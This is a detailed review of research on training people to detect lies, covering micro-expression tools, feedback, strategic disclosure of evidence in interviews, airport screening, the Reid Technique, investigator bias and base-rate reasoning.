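The main alternative to verbal content training is based on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that liars feel fear, guilt or delight, and that these emotions show on their faces despite attempts to hide them. His Micro Expression Training Tool shows trainees a photograph of a face expressing one of seven emotions. The photograph appears for a tenth of a second, between two pictures of the same person with a neutral face, and the trainee picks the emotion from a list. A companion program does the same for subtle expressions, which last longer but involve only part of the face.

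People do learn to recognise expressions this way, but for lie detection the theory also requires that liars show such expressions more often than truth-tellers, and that judges can tell what an expression means. Zloteanu and colleagues point out that even when researchers examined recordings frame by frame, they found very few emotional cues and no emotion that occurred only in lies. A traveller may show fear because of a smuggled package or an unpleasant official.

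Jordan and colleagues found that the micro-expression tool gave people no advantage over bogus training, but on its own the experiment is weak evidence against the tool. With about 30 people in each group and five videos per person, chance could produce a difference of about 11 percentage points between two groups, so the experiment would easily have missed a gain of four points.

Zloteanu and colleagues ran a more sensitive test. They divided 106 people into three groups. One group of 39 trained with both of Ekman's programs. Another 38 took a bogus course that showed only neutral faces, which the researchers said would teach them to notice subtle differences that reveal deception. The remaining 29 had no training. Everyone then judged 40 videos. In half of them, people described holidays they had or had not taken, supposedly for a travel documentary. In the other half, speakers had watched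 either a film of a surgical operation or footage of a Hawaiian landscape, and they either described it truthfully or pretended to have seen the other film. They could win £10 by being convincing.

The operation film should have favoured the emotional approach, because senders had to hide their disgust at the surgery they had just watched while talking about a beach. But training had no effect on judgments, whichever type of lie people saw. With 40 videos per person, chance differences between the trained and bogus groups would mostly stay within about three and a half points, so the study should have detected a gain as large as that from verbal courses, but it could have missed a smaller one.

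In a separate study of 41 people, the same researchers tested whether those who are naturally good at reading faces are also good at detecting lies. Participants identified 65% of the micro-expressions, compared with 14% expected from guessing, but their scores were unrelated to their accuracy in judging lies (a correlation of 0.002). Participants with more empathy were worse at judging lies (a correlation of −0.38), and Zloteanu and colleagues suggest that they mistook faked feelings for real ones. The second correlation is uncertain because the sample is small, but neither result gives any reason to expect that more practice with faces would help.

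A 2019 experiment with older adults had a similar result. Training made them considerably better at recognising emotions, but the improvement in lie detection came in the untrained control group, which surprised the researchers.

Supporters of the emotional approach reply that laboratory lies are too trivial to arouse strong feelings. Some evidence supports this. In Hauch and colleagues' meta-analysis, training in nonverbal or vocal cues had no effect when senders had no special reason to succeed (0.011, five studies), but a positive effect when they had a moderate incentive (0.451, four studies). The only such study with highly motivated senders, which had 20 participants, found a negative effect.

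Hartwig and Bond's equations provide a broader test because they measure how much information the behaviour contains, whether or not judges can use it. Lies with strong emotion were about as predictable as lies without it (combined correlations of 0.55 and 0.51), and highly motivated lies were no more predictable than unmotivated ones (0.55 and 0.54). Most of the highly motivated senders were covering up real crimes. One explanation is that high stakes affect honest people too, since an innocent suspect is also desperate to seem credible. Levine complains that the low-stakes reply makes the theory impossible to disprove, because its supporters tend to infer from the absence of cues that the stakes were low.

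Some courses that include faces have had positive results. Matsumoto and colleagues (2012) taught people verbal and nonverbal indicators of lying, in a study meant to support law enforcement officers. Trainees became better at recognising both lies and truths, and no longer showed the truth bias they had before the course. This is encouraging because greater suspicion alone would not have made them better at recognising truths. The improvement appeared in videos of mock crimes but not in videos of people stating opinions.

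The result is weak evidence about faces in particular, since trainees also learned to analyse what senders said, and the verbal training may account for the whole effect. The paper also has a commercial connection to Humintell, which distributes it on its website and whose products and workshops Levine cites as part of the lie-detection training industry. The finding may still be correct, but a buyer should look for a replication by people who do not sell the course.

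### Teaching one cue instead of many

If verbal content is the best choice, a designer still has to decide how many verbal cues to teach. Nineteen criteria are a lot to keep in mind while listening to someone talk. The simplest alternative is a single-cue rule, under which judges base their decision on one feature alone.

Hartwig and Bond offer some support for relying on one good cue. The strongest cue in each sample correlated 0.43 with lying, compared with 0.52 for all the cues together, and equations with many cues did no better than equations with few. A judge who used one good cue would therefore lose only part of the available information. The judge would also not have to weigh conflicting signs, such as a detailed account from somebody who fidgets, and would have no reason to fall back on appearance.

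It is hard to know the right cue in advance. Hartwig and Bond identified the strongest one after the results were known, and picking the best of ten cues in this way exaggerates its strength. With 64 senders, the best of ten worthless cues would typically reach a correlation of more than 0.2 by chance. Someone who relies on one cue also has no others to use if it fails in a new setting.

The number of details is the strongest candidate for a cue to teach. It ties for the strongest effect among the well-studied cues, people can learn to recognise it quickly, and it works on transcripts as well as recordings. At its average strength, a rule based on it would give 56% correct judgments, less than trained judges already achieve. Such a rule therefore makes sense mainly where detail separates lies from truths better than usual, which is more likely when senders describe an event at some length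 than when they state an opinion or answer yes or no.

Trainees also need to know how much detail to expect. An honest account of a routine bus journey contains less detail than an honest account of a robbery, so trainees who applied a threshold suited to the robbery would mistake truthful accounts of the journey for lies. A course should therefore include statements from the trainees' own setting that are known to be true, to show them how much detail honest people ordinarily give there.

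## Feedback, practice and training in questioning

Telling trainees whether each judgment was right has hardly improved their accuracy, and courses of 20 minutes or less have had no measurable effect. The largest gains come from courses that teach people to question the person they are judging instead of just watching or reading. However, few experiments have tested such courses, and the people who developed the methods ran most of those experiments.

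### Feedback on right and wrong answers

Feedback is appealing because the trainer does not need to know which cues work, as trainees are supposed to learn these from their own results. This follows Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that people repeat rewarded behaviour and drop punished behaviour. Feedback helps with many other tasks. Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.41 across 607 comparisons.

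Feedback has a much smaller effect in lie detection. Hauch and colleagues found four studies of accurate feedback, with 712 judges and an average g of 0.189, or about two percentage points on a test of 20 statements. Most of that average comes from a 1985 experiment by Zuckerman and colleagues, which had an effect of 0.692. Without it, the average is 0.062, which is less than one percentage point and could easily be due to chance.

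Hauch and colleagues suggest that trainees learn from feedback only whether they were right, not which features of the statement they should have used. Weak cues make this worse. Suppose a trainee calls every statement with few details a lie. At the cue's average strength, this rule would be right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The trainee would have to judge about 270 statements before this difference became clear, but a typical experiment uses about 20.

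Feedback at work is usually poorer still. Customs officers learn the truth only about the travellers they search. An officer who searches a nervous traveller and finds drugs may conclude that nervousness gives smugglers away, and never hears about the calm smugglers who walked past. This may be one reason experience alone does not make people better at detecting deception. But participants in the experiments received feedback on both lies and truths after making their judgments, and it still helped very little.

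Feedback could improve lie detection by teaching people real cues or by making them try harder. In 2007, Porter and colleagues compared accurate feedback with false feedback, which could help only by increasing effort. Neither kind improved accuracy.

An earlier experiment seems more encouraging. Porter, Woodworth and Birt (2000), in *Truth, lies, and videotape*, studied Canadian federal parole officers over two days of training. On the first day, 32 officers judged six videos before training and six after it. Five weeks later, 20 of them returned, judged six more videos, trained again and judged a final six. Their accuracy was 40.4% at the start and 76.7% on the final set. Three groups of students judged the same 24 videos. One received feedback after each answer, another received feedback and information about cues, and a control group received neither. Overall, the officers and both student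 groups that received feedback became more accurate than the control group.

The officers' rise of 36 points overstates the effect of the training. The control group also began at or below chance, yet it got 62.5% of the final set right, so the last videos may have been easier, or practice alone may have helped. The officers finished 14 points ahead of the control group, but part of this lead could reflect differences between officers and students, or the fact that 12 officers missed the second day. Each set also had only six videos, so a single video that everyone misjudged would lower a group's score by 17 points.

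Hauch and colleagues calculated a very different figure from the same experiment by Porter and colleagues: −1.112, the lowest effect among the six studies with tests before and after training. At least one trained group must therefore have gained far less than the control group on the tests that Hauch and colleagues compared. The experiment is weak support for feedback because its results depend so much on the choice of videos.

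Feedback might be more useful to trainees who already know what to look for. Three studies with 488 judges combined feedback with training in nonverbal cues, and two of these also taught vocal cues. Vrij, who trained police officers, got an effect of 0.485, and deTurck and colleagues got 0.541. Fiedler and Walka (1993) got 1.495, one of the largest effects in the field. Using the lens model, they also found that trainees noticed the cues and applied them in their judgments.

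In Fiedler and Walka's experiment, however, feedback added only 0.135 to the effect of training in nonverbal and vocal cues, which was 1.360 without it. Ten studies of training in such cues without feedback had an average effect of just 0.213, which suggests that the cues worked unusually well with Fiedler and Walka's senders. Feedback is a reasonable addition to a course on cues because it is easy to add, but it is unlikely to make up for weak cues.

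Agent99 Trainer, a computer course on verbal, vocal and nonverbal cues, built in feedback through pop-up quizzes on the cues. Two studies of it found large improvements, averaging 0.973. But neither study had an untrained group, and Porter and colleagues' control group shows how much scores can rise without training.

### Length, medium and practice

Hauch and colleagues also compared courses by how trainers delivered them. Many studies did not report these details, so the number of studies varies between comparisons.

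| Feature of the course | Studies | Participants | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 20 minutes | 4 | 384 | −0.030 | −0.217 to 0.157 |
| 21 to 60 minutes | 7 | 1,159 | 0.391 | 0.271 to 0.511 |
| 61 to 180 minutes | 3 | 201 | 0.491 | 0.160 to 0.822 |
| Written material only | 10 | 940 | 0.470 | 0.334 to 0.605 |
| Written material with lecture or video | 11 | 1,477 | 0.443 | 0.337 to 0.549 |
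| Lecture or video only | 7 | 848 | −0.067 | −0.205 to 0.071 |
| Practice examples | 11 | 1,715 | 0.341 | 0.225 to 0.456 |
| No practice examples | 16 | 1,330 | 0.354 | 0.256 to 0.453 |
| Live trainer | 19 | 2,298 | 0.360 | 0.275 to 0.445 |
| No trainer present | 10 | 1,216 | 0.267 | 0.148 to 0.386 |

Very short courses look useless, and Hauch and colleagues recommend at least an hour, but the evidence for a full hour is weak. Courses of 21 to 60 minutes already had an effect of 0.391, and the three studies of longer courses, with 201 participants, provide too little data to show that more time increases it. The gap between the shortest courses and the rest is also less certain than it appears from the intervals. The effects of courses of similar length varied about five times as much as chance would produce, so the differences between the three lengths could be due to chance.

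The difference between written and spoken material is harder to dismiss, because it is larger than chance would usually produce even after a similar allowance for scatter. Hauch and colleagues think written instructions work better because people can reread them at their own pace, which is plausible, particularly for courses that teach a long list of criteria. But nobody assigned the 28 courses to a medium at random, and the lecture courses may also have taught worse cues.

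Practice examples made no difference, which is surprising for what most people would call a skill, but the studies varied so much in other ways that a modest benefit could have been hidden. Separate evidence indicates that practice makes people rate verbal criteria more consistently, and trainees who cannot agree on whether an account contains a criterion are unlikely to use it well. The size of the training group did not matter either. Courses for up to six people had an average effect of 0.308, and courses for seven to 30 had 0.285.

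Having a live trainer gave a slight advantage, which could be due to chance. On this evidence, someone designing training on a small budget could drop the trainer before the handout.

There is much less evidence on how long the benefit lasts, because most studies had only one test. Porter and colleagues waited five weeks, but they trained the officers again before the final test, so the 76.7% does not measure what the officers had retained. Hauch and colleagues call for tests after various delays and recommend several sessions for professionals. They also expect some resistance, partly because a new method may contradict what officers believe they have learned on the job. Akehurst and colleagues suggested that police officers might also be "out of practice at being taught".

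### Training interviewers to time the disclosure of evidence

In all these courses, trainees judge statements that somebody else obtained, and those statements may contain few signs of lying. Hartwig and Bond's results support instead teaching trainees to question people in ways that bring out more of these signs. Levine also expects that considering the content and context of what people say, and persuading them to be honest, will work better than watching how they behave.

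Allowing people to ask questions is not enough to make them better at detecting deception. Hartwig and colleagues asked 30 experienced criminal investigators, who had been police officers for 22 years on average, to question one mock suspect in any way they liked. Each also watched a video of a colleague questioning another suspect. In both roles, they correctly judged whether the suspect was lying 56.7% of the time.

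Interrogators often begin by telling the suspect what evidence they have, which allows a guilty suspect to invent a story that fits it. If the interviewer holds the evidence back, guilty suspects tend to leave out or deny incriminating facts, while innocent suspects usually mention them because they believe they have nothing to hide. The interviewer can then compare the suspect's story with the evidence.

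Hartwig and colleagues first tested whether it matters when interviewers reveal evidence, without training anyone. They recruited 64 students as suspects. The guilty ones stole money from a briefcase in a shop, and the innocent ones had to touch the same briefcase for another reason, so the witness reports and fingerprints were genuine for both groups. Another 128 students watched the interviews and judged 61% of the suspects correctly when the interviewer revealed the evidence at the end, compared with 42% when the interviewer revealed it at the start.

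In the training experiment, published in 2006, 82 police trainees each read a case file and interviewed one mock suspect. Half of them had taken a course of about three hours, which taught them to proceed in four steps:

1. Find the facts in the file that could incriminate the suspect, and plan questions about them.
2. Ask the suspect for a free account of the day, without mentioning the evidence.
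3. Ask specific questions about the incriminating facts, still without revealing the evidence. If a witness saw the suspect's car near the scene, for instance, ask whether the suspect has a car, what it looks like and where it was that day.
4. Reveal the evidence only at the end.

The trainees practised on one another several times. The course did not teach any general cues to deception.

| | Untrained | Trained |
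|---|---|---|
| Liars judged to be lying | 55% | 86% |
| Truth-tellers judged truthful | 57% | 85% |
| Correct judgments overall | 56.1% | 85.4% |
| d′, treating each group as one judge | 0.3 | 2.1 |

The interviews suggest that the questioning method produced this result. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, but truth-tellers did not. Trained interviewers also tended to call a suspect a liar when the story conflicted with the evidence, and untrained interviewers did not do so reliably. Greater suspicion cannot explain the result, because the trained group also recognised more truth-tellers. Access to evidence cannot explain it either, because both groups had a case file.

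The size of the benefit is uncertain. Each trainee made only one judgment, so the result is 35 correct answers out of 41 against 23 out of 41. The true gain could plausibly be from 11 to 48 percentage points.

The method also works only if the interviewer has accurate evidence that the suspect doesn't know about and the suspect talks. Innocent people sometimes lie too, for example to hide something embarrassing, and a trained interviewer might then mistake the contradiction between their account and the evidence for a sign of guilt.

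### Later tests of interview training

Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language model based AI suspects*, tested whether people could learn the method with fewer resources. Granhag had also worked on the 2006 experiment, so this is not an independent replication. The study had 78 non-professional interviewers in three groups of 26. One group had no training. Another spent about 20 minutes on written and video instructions to withhold evidence at first and then reveal each piece gradually, from a vague hint to the exact source. The third received the same instructions and spent about 30 more minutes questioning two chatbots instructed to play guilty suspects.

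After each practice interview, the experimenter told the interviewer whether the AI suspect had lied and whether the interviewer had disclosed evidence too early or in a poor order. This feedback is much more informative than "right" or "wrong" alone. Each interviewer then interviewed one human mock suspect by video call. In each group, 13 of the suspects lied and 13 told the truth.

| | No training | Instructions | Instructions and AI practice |
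|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overall | 46.2% | 61.5% | 88.5% |
| Liars recognised | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Truth-tellers recognised | 3 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.62 | −0.42 | +0.56 |

The group with AI practice did significantly better than the untrained group, but its lead over the group with instructions alone was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Nearly all the improvement was in recognising honest people. Interviewers without AI practice leaned towards judging people to be lying, perhaps because the evidence looked incriminating, while those with practice leaned towards believing them.

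Li and colleagues suggest that the practice gave interviewers a clear picture of how liars behave, so honest suspects stood out. This could fail with real suspects, because both AI suspects followed a simplified pattern of evasion and denial and the honest volunteers were unusually open. The design also can't separate the effects of practice, feedback and extra time. Interviewers who had practised did not use the gradual method of disclosure more often than those who had only read and watched the instructions. Li and colleagues describe the advantage over instructions alone as "not particularly robust".

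Other attempts to train interviewers have produced smaller gains. In one, police investigators learned to ask people how they had made the plans they described, since liars may not have prepared for such questions. Many of the trained investigators asked about planning, and none of the untrained ones reported doing so for strategic reasons. However, the trained investigators were 65% accurate and the untrained ones 55%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Teaching people to ask different questions seems to be easier than making their judgments more accurate.

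Judges who cannot ask questions may benefit when somebody else asks good ones. Sandham (2020), in *Improving professional observers veracity judgments*, showed 30 untrained police officers 12 interviews each. The officers were right 68% of the time when the interviewer disclosed the evidence gradually, and did significantly worse when the interviewer withheld it until late. This raises doubts about the best timing, because the 2006 course taught late disclosure. An organisation that relies on observers could still gain more by training its interviewers than by training the observers.

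### Training airport agents to question passengers

The most realistic test of training in questioning took place at airports, where agents usually have no evidence against the person they are talking to. Many programmes train agents to look for signs such as fidgeting and lack of eye contact. According to Inside Science, an American news service, the US Government Accountability Office examined one such programme in 2013 and found no evidence that it worked. Ormerod, one of the psychologists who developed an alternative based on questioning, said in a University of Sussex news item that looking for such signs survives as an approach because the training is cheap and agrees with folk beliefs about lying.

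Ormerod and Dando (2015), in *Finding a needle in a haystack*, compared that approach with their own method, Controlled Cognitive Engagement, in a double-blind randomised trial. Agents who use the method hold a short, friendly conversation. They begin with easy topics, which build rapport and show how the passenger normally behaves. They then ask open questions the passenger is unlikely to expect, so that the passenger commits to an account. Finally, they ask about something that should be true if the account is true. If a passenger claimed to teach at a particular school, for instance, an agent might ask how the staff get there in the morning. Agents may go through three such cycles before they decide whether to clear the passenger.

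In a presentation at Northeastern University in 2015, Ormerod and Dando described 80 trained screeners and 200 mock passengers for each method. The passengers made up their own deceptions. Science News reports that they were coached and paid to lie about their backgrounds before boarding international flights.

Agents with the new training detected 66% of the deceptive passengers, and agents who looked for suspicious signs detected fewer than 5%. Live Science's *New Airplane Passenger Screening Method Outshines Old* gives the second figure as 3%. According to the presentation, the rates were 63.4% and 2.7% in January 2012, and 74.1% and 0% in June. The agents' skill evidently did not fade in those five months, which makes this some of the best evidence that such training can last. But it applies to people who keep using what they learned, and is little evidence about those who take a course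 and rarely interview anyone afterwards.

The gap between the two methods is far too large to be luck, but it doesn't show which part of the training works. Agents check the passenger's story and also watch for changes in behaviour as the questions get harder. Ormerod emphasises the changes in behaviour, whereas Levine's argument would suggest that the content of the answers is more useful. A trial that trained one group of agents to check stories and another to watch behaviour would help to settle this. It would be more convincing if other researchers ran it, because Ormerod and Dando sell the method through a company.

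A fair comparison also requires each group's false-alarm rate. Almost all real passengers are honest, so agents who look for suspicious signs may miss nearly every liar simply because they are reluctant to act on those signs. False alarms matter even more in daily use. If one passenger in 1,000 were lying and trained agents caught 66% of liars but stopped 3% of honest passengers, they would stop about 45 honest people for every liar they caught.

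## When training raises suspicion without raising accuracy

Courses that teach signs of lying help people catch more lies but, on average, don't help them recognise more truths. Part of the gain is real skill, and the rest comes from trainees calling more people liars.

### Separate results for lies and truths

Only 11 of the 30 studies that Hauch and colleagues combined reported accuracy for lies and truths separately. In those 11 studies, which had 1,274 judges, training raised accuracy on lies by 0.422 standard deviations. It raised accuracy on truths by 0.060, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For the other 19 studies, the published averages don't show whether trainees gained skill, suspicion or both.

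The average for truths combines opposite results. Accuracy in judging truths rose significantly in six of the 11 studies and fell significantly in three. Much of this difference depends on what the course told people to look for. The table leaves out one study that did not report its aim.

| Aim of the course | Studies | Effect on lie accuracy | Effect on truth accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot signs of lying | 6 | 0.550 | −0.050 |
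| Spot signs of truth | 4 | 0.246 | 0.784 |

If a course only changed how readily people answered "lie", it would raise their accuracy on either lies or truths and lower it on the other by a similar amount. Neither row shows this pattern. People who learned signs of lying caught more lies with almost no loss of accuracy on truths, so they must also have become somewhat better at telling the two apart. Those who learned signs of truth improved on both.

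Hauch and colleagues caution that the large gain in truth accuracy may partly reflect a greater readiness to answer "truth". The smaller gain on lies fits that explanation, and its interval (0.010 to 0.483) barely excludes zero. The difference between the two effects on lie accuracy is also no longer significant without one experiment that had an unusually large effect.

Percentages make the mixture of skill and suspicion easier to see. Levine quotes figures from Frank and Feeley's 2003 meta-analysis, in which training raised lie accuracy from 49% to 55% and lowered truth accuracy from 58% to 56%. The middle column of the next table combines the untrained judges' d′ with the trained judges' c to show the accuracy expected if training had changed only the threshold. Lie accuracy is the share of the standard normal curve below d′/2 − c, and truth accuracy is the share below d′/2 + c.

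| | Untrained | Threshold change only | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies judged to be lies | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Truths judged to be truths | 58% | 54% | 56% |
| Correct overall, with equal numbers of each | 53.5% | 53.5% | 55.5% |
| d′ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| c | +0.11 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Four of the six points gained on lies came from the lower threshold. Better discrimination added two points on lies and two on truths, which cut the loss on truths from four points to two.

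Levine thinks one could reasonably conclude that training "merely makes judges more cynical". That is a little too strong for these figures, since trained judges did get better at telling lies from truths, although from a very low level. They also answered "lie" just under half of the time, about the share of lies in most experiments, so they had lost their truth bias without acquiring a lie bias.

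These d′ values are approximate. Judges have different thresholds, so averaging their percentages before applying the formula usually makes discrimination look smaller than it is. For example, Bond and DePaulo's unrounded averages (47.55% of lies and 61.34% of truths) give a d′ of about 0.23, slightly below the average of 0.24 they reported. The overall gain in the table is only two points, compared with four in the whole meta-analysis, probably because fewer studies reported lies and truths separately.

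Losing the truth bias does no harm when half of the statements are lies, but it can lower accuracy when most people are honest. If 50 of 1,000 statements were lies, trained judges would catch about three more liars than untrained judges and wrongly accuse 19 more honest people. Their overall accuracy would be 56.0%, compared with 57.6% without training. Training of this kind raises overall accuracy only if more than a quarter of the statements are lies.

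### Why a list of signs changes the threshold

A course can shift people's judgments even if everything it teaches is useless. Hauch and colleagues describe two experiments that Masip and colleagues published in 2009. One group learned supposed signs of deception, another learned supposed signs of truthfulness, and a third had no training. None of the signs was informative. After training, the first group was much more likely than before to answer "deceptive" and the second to answer "truthful", whether or not the answer was correct. The untrained group's answers did not shift.

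Training may raise suspicion without raising accuracy partly because most statements, true or false, contain at least one of the signs taught. Imagine a course that teaches five signs of lying, each of which appears in 20% of statements, whether true or false. If the signs occur independently, 67% of statements will contain at least one. With ten signs, the figure is 89%. Someone who treats any sign as grounds for suspicion will therefore suspect most honest people, and a longer list will make this worse. Someone who looks for signs of truth in the same way will believe most lies, because most lies will contain at least one.

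Trainees are probably less mechanical, but they face the same difficulty if nobody tells them how often honest people show each sign. Even valid cues can lead trainees to suspect honest people, because these cues are only slightly more common in lies than in truthful statements. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, training in valid cues and bogus training both made people answer "lie" more often.

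Hauch and colleagues suggest using verbal signs of truth to counteract the lie bias of some professionals. Learning these signs would probably make them less suspicious, but Masip's experiments imply that learning worthless signs of truth would do the same. Their employer would still need to check whether they had become better at telling lies from truths. For trainees without a strong bias, a course that teaches signs of both truth and lying seems safer than one that teaches only signs of lying.

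### The Reid Technique

The best-known method that relies partly on signs of lying is the Reid Technique. It comes from a Chicago company that, according to Kassin and Gudjonsson, has trained tens of thousands of law-enforcement professionals. An investigator first questions the suspect without making accusations and judges whether the suspect is lying. If the investigator decides that the suspect is guilty, a confrontational interrogation then follows to get a confession.

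In the first stage, investigators look for signs of deception such as long pauses, answers that sound rehearsed, looking away, slouching and grooming gestures. They also ask what John E. Reid and Associates calls behaviour-provoking questions, such as whether the culprit deserves a second chance. In one of the company's examples, the investigator asks what should happen to a staff member who sexually abused children, and the suspect replies that it depends on how often it happened.

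The company claims in its manual that investigators can learn to judge truth and deception with 85% accuracy. Kassin and Gudjonsson noted in 2004 that this was far above the performance of people in any laboratory. The police trainees who reached 85% in Hartwig's later experiment on the timing of evidence could check the suspect's story against a case file.

A mistake at this stage can have serious consequences. Someone at a conference asked the company's president, Joseph Buckley, whether his methods ever caused innocent people to confess. He answered, "No, because we don't interrogate innocent people." That assurance depends on how well investigators identify innocent people in the first interview.

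In *I'm Innocent!* (1999), Kassin and Fong tested training in the Reid method of spotting deception. They asked 16 people either to commit a mock crime (breaking and entering, vandalism, shoplifting or breaking into a computer) or to do something similar but innocent. All 16 were then interrogated on video and had an incentive to deny involvement. Forty observers watched the recordings and judged who was lying. Some had first learned the Reid method, and the others had no training.

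Overall, the observers could not reliably tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. Trained observers were less accurate than untrained ones, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their judgments. This would make sense if the course taught them to notice more cues, but those cues did not help them distinguish guilty suspects from innocent ones. An observer who has seen a suspect slouch, pause and look away can list three reasons for disbelief, even if innocent suspects do the same.

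Hauch and colleagues estimate the effect on accuracy at −0.672, but the interval is wide (−1.297 to −0.047) because the experiment had only 40 observers. The experiment is good evidence that the training did not produce the accuracy the company advertises, but weaker evidence that the course generally makes people worse at detecting deception.

Blair's 2009 experiment, which used interviews from actual theft cases, had the opposite result (1.261). Hauch and colleagues suggest that differences in the observers or the interviews might explain the conflict. Real suspects may reveal more in their answers than volunteers do, because a thief who is asked what the punishment should be is talking about his own future, not a hypothetical. Real cases may therefore be a fairer test of the method.

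Another result from Blair's experiment suggests that the content of the answers mattered. In a comparison that Hauch and colleagues list from the same paper, people who learned only nonverbal and vocal cues did worse than untrained people (−0.480). If both groups judged the same interviews, the full course must have worked because of what suspects said. But Kassin and Fong's observers also learned verbal cues, so teaching them is not enough if the suspects' answers contain little information.

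Real cases also make it harder to know who was lying. If researchers treat suspects as guilty because they confessed, and investigators sought confessions mainly from people who seemed deceptive, observers who learned the investigators' method would score well partly because they agreed with the investigators. A convincing test would use cases where physical evidence independent of the interviews showed who was guilty.

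The company objects that critics reduce its interview to 15 to 20 behaviour-provoking questions, when the core of it is questions about the facts of the case. This is a reasonable objection to treating Kassin and Fong's experiment as a test of the whole method, since the observers could only watch, not investigate. But it does not support teaching people to watch for slouching and averted eyes. If investigators detect lies mainly through the factual questions, a course could teach those and leave out the behavioural signs.

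### Investigator bias

In *He's Guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) asked whether police officers are more suspicious or better at detecting lies, and began by using signal detection theory to reanalyse earlier research. Neither training nor experience made people better at telling lies from truth, but both made them more likely to answer "deceit", a tendency Meissner and Kassin called investigator bias. According to Hauch and colleagues, the reanalysis covered only four studies of experience and two of training.

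Meissner and Kassin then tested 44 investigators, 25 from Florida and 19 from Ontario. Each watched eight suspects, four of them guilty, deny a crime. The researchers told them that between a quarter and three quarters of the suspects were lying. They compared the investigators with 20 untrained students and 20 students who had received the training from Kassin and Fong's experiment.

People with more training and experience again judged more suspects to be lying. The investigators were more confident than either group of students, but no more accurate.

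This is suggestive, but it adds less evidence about training than it seems to. The 40 students are probably the 40 observers from Kassin and Fong's experiment, because the numbers and the training match and the investigators watched the same interviews. The comparison with police also can't separate the effects of training from those of the job, or from the kind of person who becomes an investigator. Masip's experiments are better evidence that instruction itself changes bias, because their participants took the test before and after the course.

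A later experiment shows that investigators' bias is not simply a tendency to think that people are lying. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), in *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, recorded prison inmates confessing either to their own crimes or to other inmates' crimes. Believing a confession means concluding that the speaker is guilty. The researchers presented ten confessions, half of them false, to 57 investigators and 61 students.

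The investigators accepted 65% of the confessions as true, and the students accepted 55%. The investigators were therefore biased towards guilt, which makes an officer doubt denials and believe confessions. A researcher who measured only how often they answered "lie" would have mistaken this bias for trust.

Thirty-three of the investigators had special training in detecting deception, interviewing and interrogation. They accepted more of the false confessions than their colleagues did (a correlation of 0.27), but were no better at recognising the true ones (0.06). These results show no sign that the training helped, although investigators were not assigned to it at random, and departments may send officers on such courses because of the jobs they already do.

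### Confidence and other misleading signs of success

In a second experiment, Kassin and colleagues told 20 other investigators and 21 other students that exactly half of the confessions were true. These investigators accepted only 51.5% of the confessions, so the instruction had removed most of the bias. They judged 48.5% correctly, no better than guessing, but still rated their confidence at 7.03 out of 10, compared with 5.74 for the students.

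People can therefore remain overconfident after the bias has gone. In the first experiment, more confident people were somewhat less accurate (a correlation of −0.23). Confident officers have less reason to look for other evidence, and their colleagues may take their certainty as a sign of skill.

There is less evidence that training causes overconfidence than that investigators are overconfident. The evidence about training comes mainly from Kassin and Fong's study of 40 observers. Among the investigators who judged confessions, those with training were only slightly more confident than the others, and chance could explain the difference. Still, Kassin and Fong's result is a good reason not to evaluate a course by asking trainees whether they feel better at spotting lies, because their trainees were more confident but less accurate than people without training.

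Suspicion also raises scores on tests in which most statements are lies. In a 1982 training experiment by DePaulo and colleagues, 67% of the statements were lies, so someone who called every statement a lie would have scored 67%.

Police work can have the same effect. If most suspects whom officers interview are guilty, an officer who disbelieves everyone will usually be right. A mistaken suspicion may also seem confirmed when an innocent person confesses under interrogation. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) cites an American registry of more than 3,600 exonerations, in which 13% of the wrongly convicted people had confessed. Those cases have many causes besides misjudged interviews, but they show why an investigator cannot treat every confession as proof that the suspicion was right.

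In some settings, a list of suspicious signs leads to few accusations. In Ormerod and Dando's trial, the airport agents who looked for such signs missed nearly every liar, so they can't have acted on suspicion very often. One reason may be that stopping a passenger takes time and can cause an argument, whereas answering "lie" in an experiment has neither drawback. An increase in suspicion in a classroom test therefore doesn't show how often trainees will stop people at work. A programme that stops few people may also still be unable to find the liars.

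### When a lie bias is worth having

Some organisations might want more suspicious staff even if training did not make them more accurate. Missing a bomb is much worse than searching an innocent passenger's bag. If false alarms lead only to a short search or another question, it can make sense to accept many of them to avoid missing one lie.

Whether this is true depends on the base rate and on the costs of the two mistakes. Treating someone as a possible liar is worthwhile if:

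(probability of a lie) × (cost of missing it) > (probability of a truth) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose that 5% of people are lying and that judges perform like the trained group in Levine's example. Then 6.2% of the people they call liars will be lying, compared with 4.1% of the people they believe. The judgments hardly separate liars from truth-tellers, so they are useful only if a missed lie is between about 15 and 24 times as harmful as a false alarm. It would be better to check nobody below that range and everybody above it.

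Better discrimination makes this range much wider. Agents who caught 66% of liars and stopped 3% of honest people would be worth following if a missed lie were anywhere from about as harmful as a false alarm to 54 times as harmful. The 3% is an assumption, because the reports of the airport trial don't give a false-alarm rate, but the example shows that an organisation gains much more when its agents are better at telling liars from honest people than when they are merely more suspicious. If its judges are as weak as those in most training studies, an organisation that is very worried about missing lies should usually check everyone, or check people at random if it can't check everyone.

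A lie bias is most defensible when the follow-up takes little effort or money, quickly clears innocent people and uses better evidence than the first judgment. Checking a document or asking for a receipt can meet those conditions, but an accusatory interrogation does not, because it pressures innocent people and may produce a false confession.

An investigator who disbelieves an innocent suspect may also let the real offender escape. Kassin and colleagues describe a study of wrongful convictions in which DNA evidence both cleared the innocent person and identified the offender. The study covered 109 offenders who had escaped arrest, 102 of whom went on to commit 337 further crimes, including 43 homicides.

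Even where more suspicion is useful, a course on signs of lying is a poor way to create it. Nobody chooses how much more suspicious the course makes trainees, and they may mistake the change for skill. They may also stay more suspicious when they move from screening passengers to interviewing victims.

A manager can instead tell staff how common lies are, how serious each mistake is and when to check further, and can revise those instructions when circumstances change. The second experiment on confessions suggests that people respond to this kind of information, although that experiment removed a bias rather than creating one. Information about the base rate may also make training more effective. Hauch and colleagues found an average effect of 0.446 in five studies in which judges were told the proportion of lies, and 0.221 in 19 studies in which they were not. The studies differed in other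 ways, so the information may not explain the larger effect.

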